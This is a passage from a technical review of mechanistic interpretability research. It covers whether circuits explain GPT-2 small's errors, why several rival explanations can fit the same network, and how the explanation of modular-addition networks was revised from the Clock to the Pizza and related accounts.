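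The object also affects whether GPT-2 small gets the answer right. In the 300 prompts of *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, the model failed on 42 of the 45 that mentioned "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. The effect held across five random samples of prompts, with failure rates for "the keys" between 75 and 93 percent. One possible cause was a feature labelled as concerning cryptographic keys, which was active on those prompts in a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list). But removing the feature lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7 to 4.4 percent instead of raising it, so the feature was probably not the cause. The three-step algorithm can't explain the effect either, since it never uses the object.

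### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues used these failures as a test in September 2026. If a circuit explains how a model chooses an answer, it should choose the same wrong answer when the model is wrong. They had GPT-2 small choose between the two names in each of 100,000 sentences, and it chose the wrong one in 884. They then ran circuits on all of these errors and on 10,000 sentences that the model got right, and measured how often each circuit made the same choice as the model.

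The experiment tested the published circuit and circuits found by three automatic methods. ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that barely change the output. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains gates that keep or drop connections. In this experiment, all three methods used the model's own output probabilities as the target, without access to the correct answers.

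| Circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| | Resample | 0.887 | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| | Resample | 0.905 | 97.8% | 51.4% |
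| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| | Resample | 1.002 | 93.7% | 17.6% |

The published circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on only 15.2 percent of the sentences the model got wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, the circuit gave the right name on the other 85 percent or so, and it is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. Resample ablation raises agreement on these errors to 40.6 percent, but the circuit also disagrees with the model more often on sentences the model gets right, so some of the gain may come from the circuit being less accurate overall.

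The published circuit misses most of the model's errors, even when they are compared with correct answers that were similarly close calls. Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 94.9 percent of the correct answers and 14.8 percent of the errors. Automatic searches also miss errors, only partly because errors are rare. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

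The pattern isn't universal. On a task where a small model completes the documentation of Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 percent of errors and 65.6 percent of correct answers under mean ablation. On multiple-choice science questions, several of the gaps shrank once Zhang and colleagues matched the margins.

They then looked for what the published circuit was missing. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position, such as the last word or the indirect object. They used a greedy search that rewarded reproducing the model's errors and penalised both extra parts and lost agreement on correct answers. The search selected 63 additions, which they tested on 26,000 new sentences, including 225 that the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on errors and fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent on correct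 answers.

The extended circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, so overall agreement improved by 31 sentences out of 26,000. A researcher looking only at the average would hardly notice this improvement.

Two controls suggest that the search found something specific. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3 and 41.3 percent of the errors, with a median of 29.3. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the subject's name, by enough to lower agreement on correct answers as much as the extension did, reproduced only 20.4 percent. Under resample ablation, which the search had not used, the extension also raised agreement on errors from 40.9 to 60.9 percent and agreement on correct answers from 91.4 to 97.7 percent. On a fresh set of 5,200 sentences, however, the extension lowered agreement on correct answers under mean ablation by 0.85 points,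 more than the 0.5-point limit that Zhang and colleagues had set for the search.

Zhang and colleagues traced how the added heads produce mistakes. In one example, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the answer should be "Sara". The added heads send information about the object, here the bone, to the S-inhibition heads, which makes those heads less effective at steering the name movers away from "Courtney". Patching only this altered signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly matched errors. Replacing the object information with that from the same sentence with "snack" as the object restored the right answer in 107 of them. When they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. A separate route runs through five heads in the first layer, which alter how later heads retrieve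 the right name. This route alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

This gives the first causal account of why the object matters, but it doesn't identify which property of an object such as a bone or a kiss is responsible. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and the MLP layers remain untested. The circuit has 89 head-position parts, up from 26 in the original, and tracing two routes does not show what each of the 63 added parts computes.

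### Whether a circuit has to explain mistakes

A defender of the original circuit could reply that Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object, so their explanation doesn't have to cover the cases where the model fails. Completeness is relative to a stated behaviour, and the errors make up less than 1 percent of the sentences.

Zhang and colleagues answer that the task only determines which answers count as correct, while the circuit has to explain the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one omits whatever produced the model's answer, so it can't explain why the model failed.

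The reply is convincing for this circuit. The original faithfulness test averaged over all the sentences, including those the model gets wrong, and treated it as a fault if the circuit outscored the full network. Wang and colleagues also included two heads that lower the right answer's logit, which they would have had little reason to do if they were explaining only the model's successes. Most importantly, the missing information acts through the circuit's own S-inhibition heads and name movers. These same parts produce the right answers, and the published account of them omits one of their inputs, so the sticking key is a poor comparison. An input strong enough to reverse the answer on some sentences probably shifts the margin on many others.

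One can still defend a narrower claim, that the circuit explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names on template sentences that the model gets right. The error test doesn't count against that claim, but passing it wouldn't establish a broader one either. In some of Zhang and colleagues' other experiments, simply shifting the output towards the subject's name reproduced at least as many errors as using replacement values from sentences the model had got wrong, even though such a shift doesn't explain how the model made those errors.

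## Why several explanations can fit the same network

The 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects, the simpler version with half as many heads and the extended circuit with 89 parts all come close to GPT-2 small's behaviour on average, so researchers can't use an average score to choose between them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) quote six papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there were only one, and ask whether the field's criteria guarantee a single circuit.

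In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data could single out one setting of its parameters. In symbols,

$$P_\theta = P_{\theta'} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \theta'$$

where $P_\theta$ is the distribution of data that the model predicts with parameters $\theta$. The model $y = abx$ fails this condition. Setting $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ gives the same predictions as $a = 1$ and $b = 6$, so no amount of data can separate the two, although the data do fix the product $ab$.

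Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. They count two explanations as rivals if both explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Researchers develop explanations in two ways. Some start from the network, as Wang and colleagues did when they found a circuit and then worked out what its parts compute. Others start from an algorithm that could perform the task and search the network for parts that behave like the algorithm's variables. Méloux and colleagues tested both methods.

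### Networks small enough to check every candidate

In one study, researchers trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit and run each one on its own. Eighty-five of them got every answer right.

They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading assigns every neuron a gate and a cut-off that divides its activations into 0s and 1s, and it passes if these values always match the gates' outputs. The circuits had an average of 535.8 passing readings each, and 45,543 in total. The team also started from algorithms and looked for matches in the network. They tried only two ways of computing XOR, and both matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

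Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations by the circuit route and 8 by the algorithm route. With five neurons in each, the medians were about 910,000 and 3,700, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit route, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one by the algorithm route. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four functions.

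The team also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The network had 128 neurons in each of its first two hidden layers, which made it too large to search in full, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

### One circuit with 24 readings

A second XOR network of the same size had 59 passing circuits and 114,230 readings. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit with two neurons in each hidden layer. Some of these readings treat the circuit's first neuron as a NAND gate, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, while others treat it as a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. Both fit because the neuron has three levels of activation, and the cut-off between 0 and 1 can go in either gap between those levels.

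| Inputs | Activation of the first neuron | Read as NAND (cut-off −0.003) | Read as NOR (cut-off 0.321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we read the first neuron as $p$ = NAND and its neighbour as $q$ = NOR. We can then read the network as computing XOR with $\neg(p \to q)$, which is 1 only when $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, or with $(p \lor q) \land \neg(p \to q)$. The extra term never changes the answer, but the two formulas describe the network differently. If the shorter one is right, the neuron that computes $p \lor q$ has no effect on the output, which a researcher could check by ablating it.

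The 24 readings produce only six different sets of values on the four possible inputs. Readings that produce the same values differ only in what a gate would do with combinations that never arise, such as $p = 0$ with $q = 1$, which would require the inputs to be both 1 and both 0. A researcher can still create this combination by copying the first neuron's activation from a run with both inputs at 1 into a run with both at 0. Such an experiment could rule out readings that ordinary inputs cannot.

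The choice between NAND and NOR seems to result from allowing each neuron only two values. With three values, one could say that the neuron's activation falls as more inputs are 1, and NAND and NOR would both be coarser descriptions of that relationship.

### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check whether repeated searches find the same one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran the ACDC search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran each search three times, producing 75 circuits.

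Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger. But connections that the search found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search draws from a class of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained six small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

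However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested a different set of circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test for interchangeability in each case.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternative explanations inside small groups of neurons. To answer one question with "Scar", a model must first work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. When Yavuz gave 12 chosen neurons the activations they have when the model is asked about the main character, the model answered "Simba" instead. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons, and did the same for other two-step questions.

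In three small language models, the full group of neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 10, 10 and 8 questions. On 3, 7 and 7 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough on their own. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and on 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger, although Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so half a group may be enough to overturn a narrow lead. Finding two such subsets is therefore weaker evidence that several explanations fit the same network than finding two rival accounts of how the model reaches the right answer.

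### Matching an algorithm to a network

A researcher who starts from an algorithm needs a criterion for whether a network carries it out. The usual criterion is causal abstraction, which requires that each variable of the algorithm correspond to some part of the network and that changing that part have the same effect as changing the variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task psychologists give to children and animals. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

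In one hand-built network, two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for the first two objects. Both neurons are zero exactly when the objects match, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first comparison. A researcher tests this correspondence by replacing the two neurons' values with their values from another input.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
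|---|---|---|---|
| First input | Same | Different | No |
| Second input | Different | Same | No |
| First input, with the first comparison taken from the second | Different | Different | Yes |

The answer to each input is no, so a yes after the swap is good evidence that the neurons carry the comparison. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

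Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Researchers therefore transform a layer's activations with an invertible function called an alignment map, swap part of the result and transform it back. They search for the map that makes the swaps work best. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation matched the comparison algorithm to a network trained on the task, after an attempt to match it to groups of neurons had failed.

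### When the map does the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without the linear restriction. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect match in every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
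- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The conditions are fairly mild, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that some networks violate them. When they hold, a layer's activations still identify the input, so a sufficiently complex map can compute any variable of any algorithm from those activations. Every output is also reachable from every layer, so the map can turn a swap into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then does the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

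Experiments showed that a search can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues took Pythia models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects, and tried to match them to an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With a complex enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent. The networks fail the task, so the theorem does not cover this case, and the map itself must have learned to solve the task.

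The searches also had limits. On the pair-comparison task, an algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50 percent accuracy with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps being too small. On the indirect-object task, maps trained with one set of names did badly on new names.

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Without strict limits on how physical states correspond to computational ones, far too many objects would count as running a given program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that fits it, but they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour.

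### From rival explanations to incomplete ones

These results suggest an argument against treating a perfect score as proof of completeness:

1. A complete explanation of a behaviour is the only correct one.
2. Several incompatible explanations pass every test.
3. So passing the tests does not show that an explanation is complete.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are too strong as they stand.

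The claim that a network has only one correct explanation is plausible only at a fixed level of detail. In their work on explanatory faithfulness, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. But they also follow the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing between the goal of a computation, its algorithm and its physical implementation. Explanations at these three levels differ but do not conflict. The argument can rest on the weaker premise that two explanations cannot both be right if they contradict each other.

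Rival explanations don't always conflict. In the OR network, where either head A or head B is enough on its own, Méloux and colleagues would count the circuits {A} and {B} as rivals because they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But the two are compatible, since each is part of the complete circuit.

The evidence also doesn't show that several explanations pass "every test". The 85 XOR circuits only had to give the right answers on their own, which tests faithfulness. Some of them might fail the completeness test over subsets, as {A} does. But a stricter test of circuits would not remove the ambiguity in how to read a single circuit. Swapping values is a stricter test of a reading, yet when Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR in the second XOR network, four of them passed it.

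New tests can also distinguish between explanations that earlier tests could not. For example, the test on GPT-2 small's mistakes distinguished between two indirect-object circuits with similar faithfulness scores.

If two contradictory explanations of a network pass the same tests, those tests are not enough to establish either one, though one of them may still be right. A researcher who reports a perfect score should therefore also say how hard anyone has looked for a rival explanation.

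### Choosing between rivals, or keeping several

One response is to count equivalent explanations as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its method compares two networks without first interpreting either. It makes variants of each network by altering components outside the circuit, and then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of its own parent or to those of the other network. If the networks share an interpretation, the parent should be closer only about half the time. The score is

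$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

where $s$ is the number of times the parent is closer in $2n$ comparisons. It is 1 if the parent is closer in half of them and 0 if it always is.

The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against each other. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and networks with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average. The score was 0.01 between networks that sort and networks that look for duplicates. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, while scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92.

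This is useful for deciding whether an explanation of one network also applies to another, but it is less useful for comparing two explanations of the same network. A network whose neurons had only two levels of activation could implement the NAND reading but not the NOR reading, so the definition would treat the two readings as different. The method also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and the definition depends on a chosen level of abstraction.

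Restricting the map directly addresses the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task, whereas the most complex maps matched it at every stage of training. But the restriction needs a justification. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though other researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences that way. The restriction would not help with the XOR networks either, because the competing explanations there needed only a cut-off on each neuron.

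Geiger and colleagues prefer to ask whether an explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names, which suggests that this test can rule out some explanations. The test also gives a reason to prefer linear maps where they work, since later parts of a network can probably use linearly stored information more easily. How far an explanation must generalise depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

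Researchers can also rank rivals by qualities that philosophers of science value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, were prompted partly by inconsistent accounts of networks that multiply permutations. They collect such qualities, which they call explanatory virtues, and single out three as most important for choosing between explanations. Simplicity can mean few parts, a short description or a short program that generates the explanation. Fruitfulness is success on data that nobody had when they proposed the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

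$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that explanation $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuit explanations well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on fruitfulness and on unification, the ability to explain many observations together.

The XOR readings all fit the data perfectly, so only complexity distinguishes them, which favors the shorter formula $\neg(p \to q)$. But that formula implies that one neuron plays no part in the computation, so it would be false if ablating that neuron changed the output. Simplicity is a reason to test one explanation before another, but it is a poor substitute for testing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation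 in their networks.

The remaining option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same results. They add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Accepting both explanations works well for the NAND and NOR readings, if both are coarser versions of an account with three levels. It doesn't work for the two XOR formulas, because only one of them implies that a particular neuron matters to the output, and ablating that neuron would show that at least one formula is wrong.

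## How the explanation of modular addition was revised

Researchers have been explaining one family of small networks since 2023, and new tests have changed the accepted explanation. The networks do modular addition. Given two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $n-1$, they must produce the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $n$, written $(a+b) \bmod n$. Hours on a clock follow the same rule with $n = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task suits this research because researchers can run a network on all $n^2$ possible pairs of inputs.

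In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with $n = 113$ and wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks." They wanted to understand grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, rather suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Knowing the algorithm let them watch it form between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data. Performance on new examples stayed flat during that period, so the change looked sudden only when judged by accuracy.

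That discovery is probably a large part of why the example became popular. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) described the algorithm as "completely understandable", and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presented it as a case study. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still called the algorithm "fully reverse-engineered". *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) was more cautious, saying that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition "remains challenging".

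### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. At frequency $f$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi fa/n$, so counting from 0 to $n$ goes round the circle $f$ times. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and full turns drop out, as the remainder requires. The coordinates of the summed angle follow from school trigonometry:

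$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Finally the network compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$. The logit of $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_f \alpha_f \cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the weight the network gives to frequency $f$. Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

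One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. With $n = 59$ and $f = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score $\cos(2\pi/59)$, or 0.994. Combining several frequencies widens the margin. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with $n = 59$ that uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If we weight these equally, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answers, which are 19 away from it, score 1.89. With frequency 12 alone, answers 5 away score almost as high as the right one, because $12 \times 5 = 60$ is just over one full turn of 59. The near-ties are 23 away for frequency 18, 14 away for frequency 21 and 8 away for frequency 22, so no wrong answer scores high on all four.

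Nanda and colleagues offered four lines of evidence for this algorithm:

- The weights and activations are periodic. The network's starting representations of the numbers use six frequencies, and later components make significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).
- Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for almost all of the map from neurons to logits. The neurons' combined activity along these directions follows the cosine or sine of the summed angle, with 93 to 98 percent of the variance explained.
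- Most single neurons work at one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with products of at most two sines or cosines at one frequency explains over 85 percent of the variance.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits does serious damage, while removing everything except their components lowers the network's loss (its error score in training) by 70 percent.

Nanda and colleagues took the improvement in the last result as confirmation of their explanation, but it also means that the explanation, like the published indirect-object circuit, does better at the task than the network it describes. This matters less here because the loss was already close to zero.

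The larger gap was in the middle of the algorithm. The trigonometric formulas multiply a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, but a neuron only adds its inputs and sets negative sums to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the products were present in the neurons' activity and wrote that the attention and MLP layers compute them, but they did not show how the neurons contribute to this computation.

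### The Pizza

An attention head can multiply, because it scales the information it moves by proportions that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network does when it can't use attention this way. They trained one transformer with constant attention proportions and another with ordinary attention, both with $n = 59$. They named the rotation algorithm the Clock and concluded that the network with constant attention uses a different algorithm, the Pizza.

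With constant attention, the network can only average the two points on the circle. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\left(\cos\frac{\pi f(a+b)}{n},\; \sin\frac{\pi f(a+b)}{n}\right)$$

The part in brackets points at half the summed angle, and the factor in front sets the distance from the centre. Four pairs of hours that add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock illustrate this.

| Hours | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
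|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2 o'clock | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 6 and 10 | 8 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 |

Every midpoint lies on the line through 2 and 8, and doubling either 2 or 8 gives 4. The MLP layer therefore has to double the angle, after which the logit at each frequency is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi f(a-b)}{n}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}$$

The second factor is the same as in the Clock. The first makes the network less confident when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. Opposite points are the worst case because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 5 and 11 have the same midpoint as 6 and 12 but a different sum. No two points are exactly opposite when $n$ is odd, but with $n = 59$ and $f = 1$, numbers 29 apart have a midpoint only 0.027 from the centre. Other frequencies can compensate, because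 two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues had good evidence that the two networks differ. If a network only adds the two points, a small change to either one should affect the logits in the same way. The similarity between the two effects was 99 percent with constant attention and 33 percent with ordinary attention. The logits of right answers also depended strongly on $a-b$ in the constant-attention network and much less in the ordinary one. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention, and the measurements changed fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like as attention increased.

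Together, the two algorithms described only a minority of the transformers that solved the task. By Zhong and colleagues' criterion, 34 percent of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and no more than 12 percent of the deeper ones did. Later researchers nevertheless used a network's architecture to decide which algorithm it implemented. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), for instance, assumed that its network used the trigonometric algorithm because the network had attention.

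### How neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues had checked that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so, by imagining a layer with infinitely many neurons. Each neuron has a phase $\phi$, a shift in the wave it receives. It receives the cosine of half the summed angle, shifted by $\phi$, and cuts off the negative part. It then contributes to each answer $c$ with a weight that is also a cosine, shifted by $2\phi$. Summing over all phases gives

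$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0,\, \cos\left(\tfrac{\pi f(a+b)}{n}+\phi\right)\right)\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi fc}{n}+2\phi\right)d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\tfrac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}$$

The doubling comes from cutting off the wave's negative half, which leaves a mixture of waves, including one with twice the original frequency. Because the output weights shift by twice the phase, contributions from this doubled wave reinforce each other across neurons, while those from the other waves cancel. A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral, as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

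In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent. They also used the weights to prove an upper bound on the error without running every input, but the bound was loose, at 48 to 70 percent. The pattern was common in other networks but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in 54 of those 100 the phases passed a test for even spacing.

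The same study turned up an awkward result. The Clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance in the logits of this supposed Pizza network, and the Pizza formula explained only 86 percent. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. It adds a term to the logits proportional to

$$-\cos\frac{2\pi f(a-b)}{n}\,\cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}$$

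This term helps the right answer most when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza fails. If the term has half the strength of the main term, the factor that depends on $a-b$ stays between 0.5 and 0.75 instead of ranging from 0 to 1, and the logits look much more like a Clock's.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles but thought they mattered little to the final prediction. They had also compared the two formulas on one circle at a time, which would hide the compensation, so their 99 percent and the later 86 percent are probably compatible. But the result weakens their test, because they had treated dependence on $a-b$ as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and a network can average the two points and still show little of that dependence.

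### An approximate version of an old theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions found in networks without attention all implement the same abstract algorithm. They modelled this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a positive whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

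The theorem requires $n$ to have suitable factors, and a prime such as 59 has none. McCracken and colleagues proposed that networks use an approximate version of the theorem. At frequency 12, numbers that differ by 5 are next to each other on the circle, so a neuron that responds strongly to 20 responds almost as strongly to 15 and 25. The researchers call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different approximate coset, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

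This account explains why a few frequencies are enough. If a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random with equal weights, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 59$, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores below the correct one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Making $n$ a hundred times larger raises the number needed only to eight. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on values of $n$ spanning several orders of magnitude, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of $n$.

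They also reported that the input to nearly every first-layer neuron, before the cut-off, is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, with no products. Replacing these neurons with fitted waves generally preserved accuracy, including in transformers. Nanda and colleagues had fitted formulas with products to their neurons, but they fitted the activations after the cut-off, and the cut-off itself creates products, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

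The unification is somewhat easy to achieve. McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron built from such waves responds to an approximate coset, so nearly any network made of such neurons fits the template. The prediction about the number of frequencies is more impressive because it could have failed. So is their finding that networks trained with $n = 66$ tend to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, as the exact theorem would suggest. They acknowledge that they don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why some networks use every frequency while others use only a few.

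### The same disc in both networks

McCracken and colleagues still treated the Clock and the Pizza as different ways of implementing the abstract algorithm. In December 2025, several of the same researchers withdrew that concession. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, began with a neuron that shifts both waves by the same phase. Writing $\theta_a$ for $2\pi fa/n$, its input is

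$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi) = 2\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\cos\left(\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}+\phi\right)$$

This has the form of the Pizza algorithm, with half the summed angle and a factor that depends on $a-b$. In the Clock algorithm, attention would already have computed the full sum, so the neuron would receive a cosine of $\theta_a+\theta_b$ without that factor. If we plot what the neurons receive for every pair of numbers, the points therefore fill a disc for a Pizza but lie on the disc's rim for a Clock.

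Single neurons don't show the shape clearly, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed all the neurons at one frequency together. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two directions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points filled a disc. The supposed Clock's neurons also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, as neurons in a Pizza do. A network that received the two numbers separately, without adding them first, produced a doughnut-shaped surface, so the method can detect a difference. After examining hundreds of newly trained networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

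That conclusion goes a little too far. In their appendix, they report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also have a product term, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity, so some multiplication does occur before the MLP layer. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured also haven't disappeared. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both of the earlier measures and found that neither always separates the two kinds of attention, but in their table they still describe the difference in one of them as "very strong". The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these networks mostly average the two points and do most of the multiplying in the MLP layer.

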